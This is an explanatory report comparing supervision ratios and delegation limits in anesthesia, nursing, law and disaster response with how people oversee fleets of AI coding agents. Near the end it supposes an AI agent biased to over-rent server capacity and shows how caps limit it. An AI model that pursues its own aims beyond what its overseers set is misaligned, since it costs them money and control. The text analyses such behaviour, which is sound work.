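# Delegation boundaries and supervision ratios for autonomous AI agents

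## What it means to set a boundary and a ratio

A delegation boundary is the line between what a subordinate may do alone and what needs someone else's approval. A supervision ratio is the number of subordinates, cases or machines that one supervisor oversees at once. Hospitals have had to set both for human workers for decades, and regulators and insurers have written many of these limits into rules. Companies now face the same two choices with AI agents, systems that pursue a goal over many steps by using tools and acting on other systems. For instance, one person can start dozens of coding agents in a morning, each of which reads a program's files, edits them, runs the tests and tries again when a test fails.

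An anesthesiologist in a large American hospital often has patients asleep in several operating rooms at once. A nurse anesthetist (a nurse with specialist training in anesthesia) or a resident (a doctor still in specialist training) stays in each room. Under the policy of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, the anesthesiologist directs the care of two to four patients at a time. The anesthesiologist may delegate monitoring and other suitable tasks but keeps overall responsibility for every patient.

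Slashdot's *Creator of Claude Code Reveals His Workflow* quotes Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, on how he works. He runs five agents in numbered terminal tabs, with a system notification when one of them needs input, and another five to ten in a web browser. Kathy Kam, who leads engineering for Amazon's coding product Kiro, told Doerrfeld (2026), in *One engineer, 50 agents*, that one engineer on the team might have as many as 50 agents running.

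Each of these cases involves three decisions: what tasks the subordinate may do, how closely the supervisor watches, and how many patients or agents one supervisor covers. The numbers (four patients, five agents, fifty agents) mean little without the other two decisions.

A worker's scope of practice is the set of tasks the worker may do, with the conditions attached to them. For example, a nurse anesthetist may watch over a sleeping patient without the physician in the room. But under the regulation in PocketLaw's *Conditions for payment*, Medicare, the US federal insurer for older people, pays a physician to direct up to four such cases at once only if the physician examines each patient, prescribes the anesthesia plan and takes part in its most demanding stages. The delegation boundary in this example separates the routine middle of the operation from the dangerous beginning and end.

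No licensing board defines a scope of practice for a coding agent, so the engineer or the employer has to define one. One common guide is whether anyone can undo the result. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), calls for stricter controls on executing a trade, deleting a database or sending an email than on drafting an email or flagging a database entry. Doerrfeld reports that Kam sorts product decisions in a similar way. The team wants as many optional add-on apps as possible because they are easy to withdraw, but it gives more thought to how Kiro handles memory because users come to rely on it. Kam's distinction is about how much care people should give a design choice, but it is easy to apply to what an agent may do alone.

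People who delegate the same task to agents can supervise it in nearly opposite ways. James Russo, an engineering lead at the video company HeyGen, no longer writes code by hand. In *Engineering Judgment Matters More Than Ever*, Russo (2026) still reads every change the agents propose and spends time checking the outcome. Bronsdon (2026), in *My Robot Army*, has also handed the coding to agents but reads none of it. A separate AI model checks the evidence that the agents produce, and Bronsdon deals with the exceptions. Bronsdon treats critical infrastructure and life-threatening code differently.

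The three decisions also constrain each other. An engineer who reads every line cannot keep fifty agents busy. A manager who doubles the number of agents per engineer also changes how closely engineers watch each agent, even if the written rules stay the same.

### Direct and indirect supervision

Under direct supervision, the supervisor watches the work as it happens, in person or over a live link. Under indirect supervision, the supervisor remains available or reviews the work afterwards, but does not watch it live.

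Official rulebooks use these words in conflicting ways, which matters to anyone who wants to borrow a ratio from one. ACGME, which accredits specialist training for American doctors, stays close to the plain meaning in its *Common Program Requirements (Residency)* (2026). Supervision is direct when the supervising physician is in the room for the key parts of the encounter or monitors it live from a distance. It is indirect when the physician is elsewhere but immediately available, and it is called "oversight" when the physician only reviews the case after care.

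Medicare defines direct supervision differently. For diagnostic tests on hospital outpatients, eCFR's *Hospital or CAH diagnostic services furnished to outpatients* defines "direct" supervision as being immediately available throughout the procedure, and reserves "personal" supervision for a physician in the room. The physician can be available by live video. According to Morgan Lewis' *Virtual Direct Supervision Allowed for Incident to Medicare Billing* (2026), Medicare made the same allowance permanent in January 2026 for most services that a physician's staff provide under the physician's name. A physician down the hall who cannot see the patient is therefore supervising directly under Medicare's definition but indirectly under ACGME's.

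### Four kinds of supervisory work

The plain meanings are not precise enough to show how many subordinates one person can handle, because a supervisor may approve an action before the subordinate takes it, watch during the action, answer requests, or review the work afterwards.

A subordinate waits for a reply both when a supervisor must approve the work and when a supervisor only answers requests, but the two arrangements differ in who decides to stop. With a required approval, someone fixed the stopping point in advance, and the work halts there whether or not the subordinate sees a problem. A supervisor who only answers requests depends on the subordinate to notice trouble and ask. Such a request, whether for a decision, information or approval, is an escalation. ACGME limits how much escalation depends on the resident's judgment by requiring training programs to specify when residents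 must contact the supervising physician. Each resident must also know the limits of their own authority.

The anesthesiologist may do all four in a morning. The physician makes the plan before the operation, watches as the patient goes under and wakes up, and checks in at frequent intervals in between. Becker's ASC Review's *7 Rules for Medical Direction of Nurse Anesthetists* lists these frequent checks among Medicare's conditions. The physician also answers if a nurse anesthetist calls from another room, and sees to the patient's recovery afterwards.

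Software for running AI agents is designed mainly for answering agents' questions and reviewing their work. The screen described in Anthropic's *Agent view in Claude Code* lists every running agent and shows whether each is waiting for the user, still working or done. The user can open any agent to follow its work in full, but the point of the screen is to "jump in only when Claude needs you". Groth (2026), an independent developer, built something similar by hand. *Orchestrating a One-Person Software Factory* describes marking each agent's thread green when a change was ready for a decision, yellow when the agent needed input and red when it was stuck.

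Coding also blurs the line between approving and reviewing. Agents usually deliver their work as a pull request, a proposed change that someone must accept before it enters the shared code. The person who reads it is reviewing finished code, but is also approving a merge that has not happened yet. For safety, it matters more that the check comes before the merge, because a mistake caught then has not reached users.

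The same ratio involves very different work under each of the four kinds of supervision. The table uses made-up but roughly plausible figures for an engineer who does only one kind for an hour, first with five agents and then with ten.

| Supervisory work | Assumption | Five agents | Ten agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve before | Each agent asks 20 times an hour; each approval takes 15 seconds | 25 minutes of work | 50 minutes of work |
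| Watch during | The engineer watches one agent at a time, all hour | 12 minutes on each agent | 6 minutes on each agent |
| Answer requests | Each agent asks once an hour; each answer takes 4 minutes | 20 minutes of work | 40 minutes of work |
| Review afterwards | Each agent finishes one change an hour; each review takes 10 minutes | 50 minutes of work | 100 minutes of work |

With ten agents, the reviewing engineer has more work than fits in an hour, so either a backlog builds up or the reviews get shorter. The approving engineer can just keep up, but at 200 decisions an hour is unlikely to give each one real thought. The engineer who answers requests should have 20 minutes to spare, but requests arrive in clumps, so agents will sometimes wait in a queue and the engineer will sometimes be idle. The engineer who watches the agents works the full hour however many there are, but sees a smaller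 share of each agent's work as the number grows. A timesheet would not show that drop, because the hours stay the same.

### Microsoft's human-agent ratio

On April 23, 2025, Microsoft's *The 2025 Annual Work Trend Index* (2025) gave the number of AI agents per person its current name, saying that organizations need "a new metric: the human-agent ratio". Microsoft asked how many agents a company needs for which roles and tasks, and how many humans it needs to guide them. The full study, Microsoft's *Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2025), drew on a survey of 31,000 workers in 31 countries. Of the leaders surveyed, 36% expected their teams to be managing agents within five years.

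Microsoft says that too few agents per person leaves both people and agents underused, while too many overwhelms people's capacity for judgment and brings business risk and possibly burnout. It says the right ratio depends on the task, which is sensible, but it gives no number and no method for finding one. The word "guide" also covers all four kinds of supervisory work, and the table suggests that no single number could fit them all.

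Tomašev and colleagues ask how many agents one expert can supervise before growing too tired or letting too many mistakes through. An employer could measure both, but someone still has to decide what error rate is acceptable.

*Human-Agent Ratio* (Shah, 2026) calculates how many agents a team can supervise by dividing the weekly hours the team can spare for checking agents' work by the hours each agent requires. The formula comes from Augment Code, which sells software for running coding agents and so has an interest in the answer. In the worked example, eight engineers work a total of 320 hours a week and can spend a quarter of that, 80 hours, on oversight. Reviewing code written by people already takes 40 of those hours, which leaves 40 for agents. Each agent requires 12 hours a week, made up of 10 hours to review its eight changes at 1.25 hours each and two hours of administration, such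 as managing its permissions and logs. The team can therefore supervise about 3.3 agents (40 ÷ 12).

Shah's inputs are illustrative, and the formula leaves out the effect of interruptions. It is useful for showing how much the number of agents a team can sustain depends on how closely it supervises them. If each review took 15 minutes and nothing else changed, the same team could sustain ten agents. For a team doing small, reversible maintenance changes, Shah arrives at about 2.3 agents per engineer.

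That is still far from Kam's fifty. Some of the gap may come from differences in what people count as one agent. On Kam's team, several agents often work at the same time on planning, writing, reviewing and fixing code, so fifty agents could be working on far fewer than fifty separate tasks. Groth gave each project an orchestrator, an agent that does no building itself but starts and coordinates other agents and serves as the main point of contact. A person working this way could be described as supervising five orchestrators or thirty agents. The better count for workload is probably the number of agents that send requests and finished work to the human, while the better count for risk includes every agent that can act.

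By May 2026, the number of active agents in Microsoft's office software had grown fifteenfold in a year, according to Microsoft's *2026 Work Trend Index Annual Report* (2026). The report's web edition does not use the phrase "human-agent ratio". Microsoft now asks who reviews agents' performance and who has the authority to change the workflows they run, which brings the discussion closer to the questions of how closely to supervise agents and where to set their boundaries.

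### How researchers test a boundary or a ratio

Whether a given ratio is safe is an empirical question. Comparing supervisors who oversee many with supervisors who oversee few can give a badly misleading answer if some other factor influences both the ratio and the outcome, a problem called confounding. For example, if a hospital gives its sickest patients to anesthesiologists who cover only one room, more patients may die under close supervision even though close supervision saves lives.

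A randomized trial deals with this by assigning the arrangement by chance. A hospital might toss a coin each night to decide whether its residents have a supervisor in the building or only on the telephone. Over enough nights, each arrangement would have about the same share of sicker patients. Few hospitals would set their staffing this way, so researchers often work from records of ordinary practice instead.

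In a matched cohort study, researchers search the records for similar patients who received different arrangements. They might compare two 70-year-olds with diabetes who had the same hip operation, one whose anesthesiologist covered a single room and one whose anesthesiologist covered four. *Association of Anesthesiologist Staffing Ratio With Surgical Patient Morbidity and Mortality* (2022) uses this design and matches patients by propensity score, according to 2 Minute Medicine's *Increasing anesthesiologist coverage responsibilities associated with increased surgical patient mortality*. A propensity score is an estimate, based on recorded information, of how likely a patient was to end up in a particular group. Matching can balance only what was recorded, so frailty that the staff could see but nobody wrote down still distorts the result.

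A difference-in-differences study compares the change over time in a group affected by a policy with the change in a group that wasn't. Suppose one state starts to let nurse practitioners, who are nurses with advanced training who diagnose and treat patients, work without a supervising physician. Complications there fall by 3 per 1,000 patients, while those in a neighboring state that kept its old law fall by 2 per 1,000. The estimated effect of the new law is the difference, 1 fewer complication per 1,000 patients. This estimate assumes that complications would have changed by the same amount in both states without the new law. Nobody can observe that directly, but similar trends in the years before the law make it easier to believe.

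An instrumental variable makes people more likely to end up in one arrangement and affects their outcomes in no other way. An emergency department's staff roster can serve as one, because a patient who arrives when mostly nurse practitioners are on duty is more likely to see a nurse practitioner, for reasons unrelated to how ill the patient is. Researchers can then compare rosters to estimate the effect of seeing a nurse practitioner instead of a physician. The method fails if the roster affects outcomes in some other way, for instance if those shifts are also the busiest. Even when the method works, the result applies to patients whose roster determined which kind of clinician they saw, and may not hold for someone so ill that a physician would have stepped in on any shift.

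Results from any of these designs can sound alarming or trivial depending on how an author reports them. If 4 in 1,000 patients die under one ratio and 5 in 1,000 under another, the risk under the second is 25% higher in relative terms and 1 death per 1,000 patients higher in absolute terms. A hospital weighing extra deaths against the cost of hiring another anesthesiologist needs the absolute figure, multiplied by the number of patients it treats. Even one extra error per 10,000 actions would mean an extra error every two days for a group of AI agents that takes 5,000 actions a day.

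## What professional rules say about tasks, closeness and numbers

Medicare has limited a physician to directing four anesthetics at once since 1983. The limit predates the 2022 cohort study that compared such ratios in patient records, so it could not have been based on that evidence. Professional rules are therefore better read as records of what their drafters decided than as findings about safety. They are still worth knowing in detail because they specify things a ratio alone does not, such as when the supervisor must be present in person and who can withdraw permission.

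### Medicare's limit of four anesthetics

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs Medicare, pays physicians for "medical direction" of anesthetics that other people give. Under CMS's *Services Furnished by Physicians in Providers, Supervising Physicians in Teaching Settings* (2022), the physician must do seven things for each patient:

1. Examine and evaluate the patient beforehand.
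2. Prescribe the anesthesia plan.
3. Take part personally in the most demanding parts of the plan, including induction (putting the patient under) and emergence (waking the patient) where these apply.
4. Make sure that a qualified person carries out whatever the physician does not.
5. Monitor the anesthetic "at frequent intervals".
6. Remain physically present and available to diagnose and treat emergencies at once.
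7. Provide any care the patient needs after the anesthetic.

While directing up to four cases, the physician may not take on other work that would break any of the seven conditions. The regulation does not define "frequent".

The physician alone must record in the patient's chart that all this happened, and the copy of the regulation on the legal website FindLaw, last updated in January 2025, still includes that duty. The word "alone" came from the nurse anesthetists' association. According to the Federal Register (1998), the US government's journal of new rules, the association did not want nurses to have to document the physician's part in a case, because a nurse might disagree about how large that part was.

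Taking on a fifth simultaneous patient mainly changes how Medicare pays the physician, rather than breaking the rule. Noridian's *Anesthesia and Pain Management*, guidance from a company that processes Medicare claims, calls medical direction "a billing distinction" for closer involvement than "medical supervision". Under an older Medicare manual on the website of the American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA), the physician earns half the solo fee for each case directed, so four similar cases at once bring in twice the solo fee. Above four, the payment drops to a flat three "base units" per case. Base units are Medicare's measure of a procedure's complexity, so with the number fixed, a physician with five rooms earns no more for a heart operation than for a hernia repair.

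Even four is hard to reconcile with the seven conditions early in the morning, when hospitals try to start the first operation in every room on time and every patient needs the physician at induction. In *Influence of supervision ratios by anesthesiologists on first-case starts and critical portions*, Epstein and Dexter found that supervision lapses, when more rooms need the anesthesiologist than one person can attend, peaked before 8 a.m. The first patients of the day took an average of 22.2 minutes from entering the room until the anesthesia team released them for surgical preparation. If a physician had to stay throughout, the last of four patients who arrived together would wait 66 minutes.

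Even going from two rooms to three had a large effect on lapses at these first starts. The remedy was to stagger the starts or bring in more anesthesiologists for the early morning. Epstein and Dexter tie the workable number of rooms to the chance that critical moments coincide and to whether a colleague can cover, two factors that Medicare's rule leaves out.

### Letting states opt out of supervision

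A separate federal rule covers whether a nurse anesthetist needs a supervising physician. *“Physician Supervision” and “Medical Direction” Made Simple*, a leaflet from the American Association of Nurse Anesthesiology, explains the difference between the two terms. Hospitals must require supervision to take part in Medicare, unless their state has opted out, while medical direction is an optional way to bill. Any physician can supervise, except in a surgical center, where only the operating physician can, so the official supervisor may be a surgeon who is busy operating.

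In 1997 Medicare officials proposed dropping the federal requirement and leaving the matter to state law. They issued a rule to that effect in January 2001, and wrote in the Federal Register (2001) that no study in the previous ten years had shown a need for federal intervention. A new administration delayed the rule and then withdrew it. Its replacement, CMS's *Medicare and Medicaid Programs; Hospital Conditions of Participation* (2001), kept the requirement but let any state's governor opt out. Officials stressed that, without clear research, it was "impossible to definitively document outcomes" of independent practice. Between January and November, they had shifted the burden of proof from the requirement's supporters to its opponents, so the same lack of evidence that had been a reason to remove the requirement became a reason to keep it.

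To opt out, a governor sends CMS a letter attesting that the governor has consulted the state's boards of medicine and nursing, and that opting out is in the best interests of the state's citizens and consistent with state law. The proposal drew more than 28,500 comments. Some commenters asked for a firmer test, such as requiring that access to anesthesia improve without a loss of quality. CMS refused to set one and promised to accept each letter "on face value, with no independent CMS scrutiny".

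A governor can also withdraw an opt-out at any time. Commenters warned that this would create uncertainty for hospitals, and some suggested that an opt-out should last at least a year. Such a withdrawal happened in Montana. According to AANA's *Fact Sheet Concerning State Opt-Outs And November 13, 2001 CMS Rule* (2026), one governor opted out in January 2004, and the next withdrew the opt-out in May 2005 and restored it a month later.

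By July 2026, 27 states and Guam had opted out of the federal supervision requirement, though Utah and Wyoming did so only for certain small or rural hospitals. Ohio was among the latest. According to AANA's *Ohio Opts Out of Physician Supervision for CRNAs* (2026), a state law that took effect in June 2026 replaced "supervision" by a physician, dentist or podiatrist with "collaboration", and the governor then wrote to CMS that the federal requirement was no longer needed. Hospitals in any of these states can still require supervision.

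An opt-out removes only the federal requirement, and the two professions disagree about what state rules still require. In 2001 the anesthesiologists counted one state, New Hampshire, whose laws let nurse anesthetists work without physician supervision. The nurse anesthetists counted 39 with no "supervision" requirement in their scope-of-practice laws, and academic researchers counted 18 that allowed independent practice. The counts differed depending on whether hospital licensing rules were considered and whether words such as "direction" and "collaboration" were taken to mean supervision. More recently, ASA (2026) quotes Michael Beck, who chairs its task force on state advocacy, as saying that nearly all states require "supervision or other oversight", while AANA finds no supervision requirement in the nursing or medical laws of 45. Both claims could be true, because "other oversight" can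 cover many arrangements.

CMS had also promised that a federal research agency would compare outcomes in states that opted out with outcomes in states that did not. AANA says that, to its knowledge, the agency never began the comparison. *Assessing the impact of state “opt-out” policy on access to and costs* (Schneider, Ohsfeldt and colleagues, 2017) implies that it did, and cites an analysis of Medicare data from 1999 to 2005 that found no rise in deaths or complications. AANA's account seems more likely, since the nurse anesthetists it represents would have good reason to publicize a favorable federal study.

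### Stricter regimes abroad

In Japan only physicians may administer anesthesia. Nurses and clinical engineers (staff who run medical equipment) may assist, and *Anesthesia Assistants (Nurses and Non-nurses) in Japan* (Yoshida and Miyasaka, 2025) describes the limits on their role. Since 2015, nurses who complete a government training program may perform up to 38 listed medical acts by following manuals that physicians have approved in advance, so one approval can cover many patients. The training package for operating rooms covers eight acts, including changing ventilator settings and drawing blood from an artery. It includes no training in managing an anesthetic or handling a crisis.

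The Japanese Society of Anesthesiology therefore wants one anesthesiologist for each nurse who assists in this way, and says the anesthesiologist should not supervise several rooms at once. With a nurse watching the monitors, the anesthesiologist can leave the room for a while to do something else, which is a modest gain by American standards.

Japan keeps this ratio despite having about 8 anesthesiologists per 100,000 people, well below the recommended 20. Yoshida and Miyasaka found no high-quality Japanese studies of whether involving nurses makes anesthesia safer or more dangerous, so outcome data support the strict ratio no better than Medicare's looser one. The two ratios also apply to nurses with different training. American nurse anesthetists now train in doctoral programs, and a physician who directs four of them relies on far more skill in each room than a Japanese colleague who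 supervises one nurse trained in the government's package.

Brazil also sets the limit at one patient at a time. Its Federal Council of Medicine, in Resolution 2,174 of 2017, treats it as an ethical breach for a physician to anesthetize different patients simultaneously. An anesthesiologist who covers two rooms in Brazil therefore risks professional discipline. In the United States, the penalty for covering five is a reduced fee.

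Several European countries base their limits on the patient's health. Pann, Buchner and colleagues (2025), in *International competencies of nurses with advanced practice in anesthesia nursing*, report that nurse anesthetists in Sweden, France and Switzerland may give anesthesia to patients in the two lowest classes of a standard risk scale, meaning healthy people and those with a mild disease. Austrian nurses only assist. One of the articles they reviewed found that no European country let nurse anesthetists work without supervision. A limit based on the patient's health has an advantage over a ratio because it keeps the physician's time for the people most likely to need it, but it depends on somebody classifying the patient correctly before the operation.

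### State ratios and supervised hours

American states set ratios for other health workers too, but they do not all count the same thing. In Texas, one physician may delegate prescribing to at most seven physician assistants and advanced practice nurses, counted as full-time equivalents. (Physician assistants are clinicians who examine and treat patients under an arrangement with a physician.) The cap counts people under agreement, whether or not they are all working at the same time. Texas waives it for hospitals and for practices that serve medically underserved populations, so the legislature was evidently willing to relax the limit for the sake of access to care.

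Some states limit how many pharmacy technicians can be on duty for each pharmacist. For many years, California allowed one technician for the first pharmacist and two more for each additional pharmacist, so a pharmacy with three pharmacists could have up to five technicians. Other states allow more, and some set no limit and leave staffing to the pharmacist in charge.

States differ mostly in how long nurse practitioners must work before they get full practice authority, which is legal permission to assess, treat and prescribe without a supervising physician. Some states grant it with the license. Others first require a period of work with a physician or an experienced nurse practitioner. Vermont requires 24 months and 2,400 hours, and Illinois requires 4,000 hours and 250 hours of further training. California requires three full-time years or 4,600 hours before a nurse practitioner may work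 without a physician's standardized procedures in a group setting that includes physicians, and then three more years before the nurse practitioner may practice alone.

Illinois requires two thirds more practice than Vermont, but its nurse practitioners are unlikely to need that much more to become safe. The hours also measure only exposure, so a nurse practitioner who spent 4,000 hours on routine checkups meets the Illinois threshold as fully as one who spent them on complicated patients. Studies of what happened to patients after states loosened such laws address a separate question from whether the reasoning behind the laws is sound.

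### Rules that set duties without a number

A hospital nurse who asks an aide to take a patient's blood pressure is also delegating, many times a day and without a fixed ratio. The National Council of State Boards of Nursing and the American Nurses Association, in their joint delegation guidelines of 2019, ask the nurse to check five "rights" each time:

- Right task: the job falls within the aide's role and the employer's written policies.
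- Right circumstance: the patient is stable.
- Right person: this particular aide has the skill to do it.
- Right directions and communication: the nurse explains what to do and what to report, and the aide confirms it.
- Right supervision and evaluation: the nurse follows up and checks the result.

If the patient came back from surgery an hour ago, the nurse should probably measure blood pressure personally. The task is still suitable and the aide is still competent, but the patient may not be stable. If a stable patient turns pale, the aide must tell the nurse, who has to reconsider the delegation. Nurses may never delegate clinical judgment, so an aide can report a reading of 85 over 50 but should not decide that it is harmless.

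The nurse keeps overall accountability for the patient, and the aide is responsible for carrying out the task properly. The scheme is weak because it relies on the nurse having time to go through the checks. A nurse with twelve patients can delegate each task correctly on paper and still never have time to follow up.

Lawyers have an even more open-ended rule. Under the American Bar Association's Model Rule 5.3, a template that states adapt for their own codes, a lawyer with direct authority over a nonlawyer must make "reasonable efforts" to ensure that the person's conduct is compatible with the lawyer's professional duties. The lawyer is responsible for an assistant's misconduct if the lawyer ordered it or knowingly ratified it. A supervising lawyer is also responsible if they knew of the misconduct while the harm could still be avoided or limited but took no reasonable action.

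Rule 5.3 does not cap the number of paralegals per lawyer. A lawyer with thirty paralegals complies by making reasonable efforts to supervise them, but learns whether those efforts were reasonable only when something goes wrong and a disciplinary board reviews them. The rule's condition about knowledge gives lawyers an incentive to review less work, since less review means they discover fewer problems. However, the duty to make reasonable efforts prevents ignorance from being a complete defense.

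The National Incident Management System, the US federal framework for disaster response, treats five subordinates per supervisor as the optimum. Its 2017 edition adds that real incidents often call for a very different ratio and that commanders should use their judgment. A commander with fifteen crews at a wildfire would normally put a leader over each group of about five and deal directly with those three leaders. All fifteen crews remain under the commander, who has fewer direct reports, but bad news from the crews has to pass through an extra person.

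### Graded entrustment in medical training

Rules about licensed workers usually treat a permission as something a person has or lacks, but medical training has to grant it gradually, because every resident starts out unable to do the job and must finish able to do it alone. In 2005, Olle ten Cate, a Dutch researcher in medical education, proposed that teachers divide a specialty into "entrustable professional activities", units of work such as admitting a patient or performing a particular procedure. For each activity, supervisors decide how far they trust the trainee on a five-level scale.

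One example is a resident learning lumbar puncture, in which a doctor passes a needle between two bones of the lower back to collect fluid from around the spinal cord.

At level 1 the resident only watches. The supervisor explains how to position the patient, where to insert the needle and what to do if blood appears in the fluid.

At level 2, the resident holds the needle and the supervisor stands in the room. Early on, the supervisor may guide the resident's hands. Later, the supervisor may stay silent throughout but can still stop a badly aimed needle before it goes in.

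At level 3, the resident does the puncture while the supervisor is elsewhere in the hospital, able to come within minutes, and the two discuss it afterwards. This is the largest step on the scale because the supervisor no longer sees the mistakes and depends on the resident to call for help.

At level 4 the resident works unsupervised. For example, if a patient arrives at 3 a.m. with suspected meningitis, the resident decides to do a lumbar puncture, performs it and acts on the result. The supervisor may hear about it at the morning meeting or not at all.

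At level 5 the resident supervises a newer trainee who is at level 1 or 2.

An ordinary examination grades what a trainee has already done, but entrustment requires predicting how the trainee will treat future patients, so the supervisor has to consider more than skill. Ten Cate and colleagues also look for honesty, reliability and the humility to recognize one's limits and ask for help. A technically excellent resident who hides failed attempts should stay at level 2, where hiding them is impossible. ACGME also requires training programs to specify when a resident must call for help, which leaves fewer of those decisions to the resident.

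Each permission is narrow. Level 4 for lumbar punctures in adults may not apply to infants or to patients whose blood does not clot normally, and a full description of the activity includes such limits. It can also include an expiry date, so that a doctor who has not done a puncture for two years goes back to working with someone nearby. One resident may well be at level 4 for lumbar puncture and level 2 for inserting a chest tube. Supervising five residents overnight is therefore light work if they are all at level 4 and impossible if they are all at level 2, although the ratio is the same.

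Judgments on the scale are still subjective, because supervisors differ in how much risk they tolerate, and the same supervisor may trust a resident more on a busy night than on a quiet one. Hospitals try to limit this by letting one supervisor make the immediate decision at the bedside but having a committee decide on formal promotion to a higher level, after collecting observations from several people.

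### The regimes side by side

In the table, "other rules" means that the matter falls to other law, the hospital or the employer.

| | Medicare medical direction | State that has opted out | Japanese anesthesia guidance | Nursing's five rights | Graded entrustment | Model Rule 5.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitted tasks | The anesthetic between the physician's own steps | Whatever state law and the hospital allow | Assisting, with up to 38 listed acts | Tasks that need no nursing judgment | One named activity at one level | Work the lawyer assigns |
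| Excluded cases | None by illness, but the physician keeps the exam, plan and critical stages | Other rules | Administering anesthesia | Unstable patients | Limits written for each activity | Practicing law, under other rules |
| Supervisor's presence | In person at critical stages, available throughout | No federal requirement | Assigned to that patient, may step out | Available, with follow-up | From in the room to absent | Reasonable efforts |
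| Number | Four cases | None | One | None | None | None |
| Duty to escalate | Other rules | Other rules | Other rules | Report changes in the patient | Readiness to ask for help is a condition of trust | Other rules |
| Liability | Other rules; this one decides payment | Other rules | Other rules | Nurse for the patient, aide for the task | Other rules | Lawyer who orders, ratifies or knowingly fails to act |
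| Withdrawal of permission | Medicare refuses the fee | Governor, at any time | Other rules | Nurse takes the task back | Return to a lower level | Lawyer reassigns the work |

Only two of the six regimes specify a supervision ratio, and both concern anesthesia. Medicare's is also the only one that lists in detail what the supervisor must do for each case, which makes its ratio less arbitrary than it looks. A physician who honestly meets the seven conditions will often have to supervise fewer than the four concurrent cases allowed.

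### Where the numbers came from

Medicare's conditions came from a 1983 regulation that implemented a section of a budget law, the Tax Equity and Fiscal Responsibility Act of 1982. In 1998, when commenters objected that looser conditions would harm patients, officials replied in the Federal Register that the conditions "are not quality of care standards". The conditions specified what a physician had to do to earn a fee, and anesthesiologists were free to do more.

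That reply ended an unusual negotiation. ASA and the nurse anesthetists' association had both complained that the conditions were outdated, partly because many patients no longer had a general anesthetic and so never "emerged" from one. Officials asked the two groups to draft a replacement together. They agreed on almost everything except whether the physician had to examine each patient personally. The resulting proposal would have let the physician review someone else's examination and would have dropped the requirement to attend every induction. ASA's members then objected, and ASA changed its position, though nobody had run a new study since the proposal. Officials kept the 1983 conditions with one technical revision.

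Both professions had a financial stake in the ratio. GAO's *Payments for Medically Directed Anesthesia Services Should Be Reduced* (1992), a report by Congress's auditors, used Medicare claims from 1989. For a knee replacement in Maine, Medicare paid an average of $290 when an anesthesiologist worked alone and $175 when a nurse anesthetist did. For the same operation, it paid a total of $332 when an anesthesiologist directed two cases at once and $309 when the anesthesiologist directed four. An anesthesiologist in North Carolina earned $101 an hour working alone on prostate surgery and would have earned $214 an hour directing four such operations.

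Congress had already tried to reduce this incentive in 1987 by cutting the physician's base units by 10% for directing two nurse anesthetists, 25% for three and 40% for four. The total fee fell by smaller percentages, because base units are only part of it. The cuts had no discernible effect on how much anesthesiologists used nurse anesthetists. In GAO's interviews, 13 of 16 anesthesiologists and 23 of 30 nurse anesthetists said that ratios in their practices had stayed the same, while the others generally reported fewer cases at four to one.

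Bargaining also shaped the state laws. CMS praised a 1997 Oregon law that lets nurse anesthetists provide specified services in hospitals without medical collaboration, and described it as a compromise among the state's medical association, its hospitals and the two anesthesia professions. A U.S. Senate hearing before the opt-out rule opened with a summary that doctors called supervision a safety issue, while nurse anesthetists thought doctors were using safety to limit competition. Both motives can be present at once, and a law's text does not show which one decided it. Most opt-out states gave access to care as their reason, although Schneider and colleagues, one of whom worked for ASA, found little or no improvement in it.

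The emergency managers' ratio of five people to one supervisor owes more to custom. Their command system grew out of efforts in the 1970s to coordinate California's wildfire crews, and its designers drew on a long military and managerial habit of keeping groups small. The ratio has lasted through decades of fires and floods, which is some evidence for it, because commanders would probably have abandoned a number that failed badly. But this does not show that five works better than four or eight, because nobody assigned crews to different ratios and compared the results.

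None of the official texts here derives its number from a measured rate of harm. A limit of four does not prove that four is safe or that five is dangerous, and a state's removal of a limit does not prove that the limit was useless. The rules also don't show what people do in practice. Medicare's proof that a physician attended an anesthesia induction is a chart entry by the physician who receives the fee. An observer in the operating room, or a log of who entered and when, would be better evidence of supervision.

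## Theory: when to delegate and how many one person can oversee

The supervision ratios in professional rules came largely from bargaining and custom. Economists and engineers have instead tried to derive such limits from what a subordinate wants, how often it needs help and how long helping takes. Most of their models describe employees, robots or factory machines, and each makes at least one assumption that may not hold for AI agents.

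### Setting limits for a biased subordinate

Economists often trace the theory of delegation to Bengt Holmström's 1977 doctoral thesis. The theory's central tension, described in *Delegated Search Approximates Efficient Search* (2018), is that a subordinate with more freedom can find better actions but can also use that freedom to pursue other aims. In these models, the supervisor cannot pay for good choices and can only decide which actions to allow.

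Suppose a manager lets an AI agent rent server capacity for a website. Capacity runs from 0 (no servers) to 1 (the most the site could ever need). The best amount depends on how many visitors are coming, which the agent can work out but the manager can't. As far as the manager knows, every amount in that range is equally likely to be best. The loss is the square of the error, so doubling the error quadruples the loss. The agent always aims for 0.2 more than the best amount, perhaps because its developers trained it to put avoiding outages above almost everything else.

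The manager has three options:

- **No delegation.** The manager rents 0.5, the midpoint. The expected loss is 1/12, or 0.083.
- **Free choice.** The agent overshoots by 0.2 every time, so the loss is 0.2 squared, or 0.040.
- **A cap at 0.8.** When the best amount is below 0.6, the agent still overshoots by 0.2 and the loss is 0.040. When it is above 0.6, the agent hits the cap and rents 0.8, which is at most 0.2 too much or too little. The average loss in that range is only 0.013. Weighting the two ranges by 60% and 40% gives an expected loss of 0.029.

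The manager does best with a cap of 0.8. In general, the cap should equal the supervisor's best guess of the right amount, given that the subordinate has hit the cap (Ball and Gao, 2023, *Benefiting from Bias*). The agent hits a cap of 0.8 whenever the best amount is between 0.6 and 1, so the manager's best guess is the midpoint, 0.8. A cap of 0.6 would lose the manager 0.040 on average, no better than having no cap.

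A cap can also let a manager benefit from an agent that would be dangerous if it could choose freely. If the agent aimed 0.3 too high, free choice would produce a loss of 0.090, worse than not delegating. A cap at 0.7 reduces the loss to 0.054. The best cap falls to the manager's own guess of 0.5 only when the bias reaches 0.5, and at that point there is nothing left to delegate.

The manager may not know which way the agent leans. Laussel and Long (2019) studied voters who write a constitution before they know a politician's preferences, and found that the voters should set both a floor and a cap. In the server example, if the agent might aim 0.2 too high or 0.2 too low, a floor at 0.2 and a cap at 0.8 bring the loss to 0.029 in both cases. Tanner (2018), in *Optimal Delegation Under Unknown Bias*, found that one cap for every subordinate is best if the supervisor dislikes large errors enough.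 Otherwise, the supervisor does better by offering subordinates a choice of terms, because their choices reveal something about their bias.

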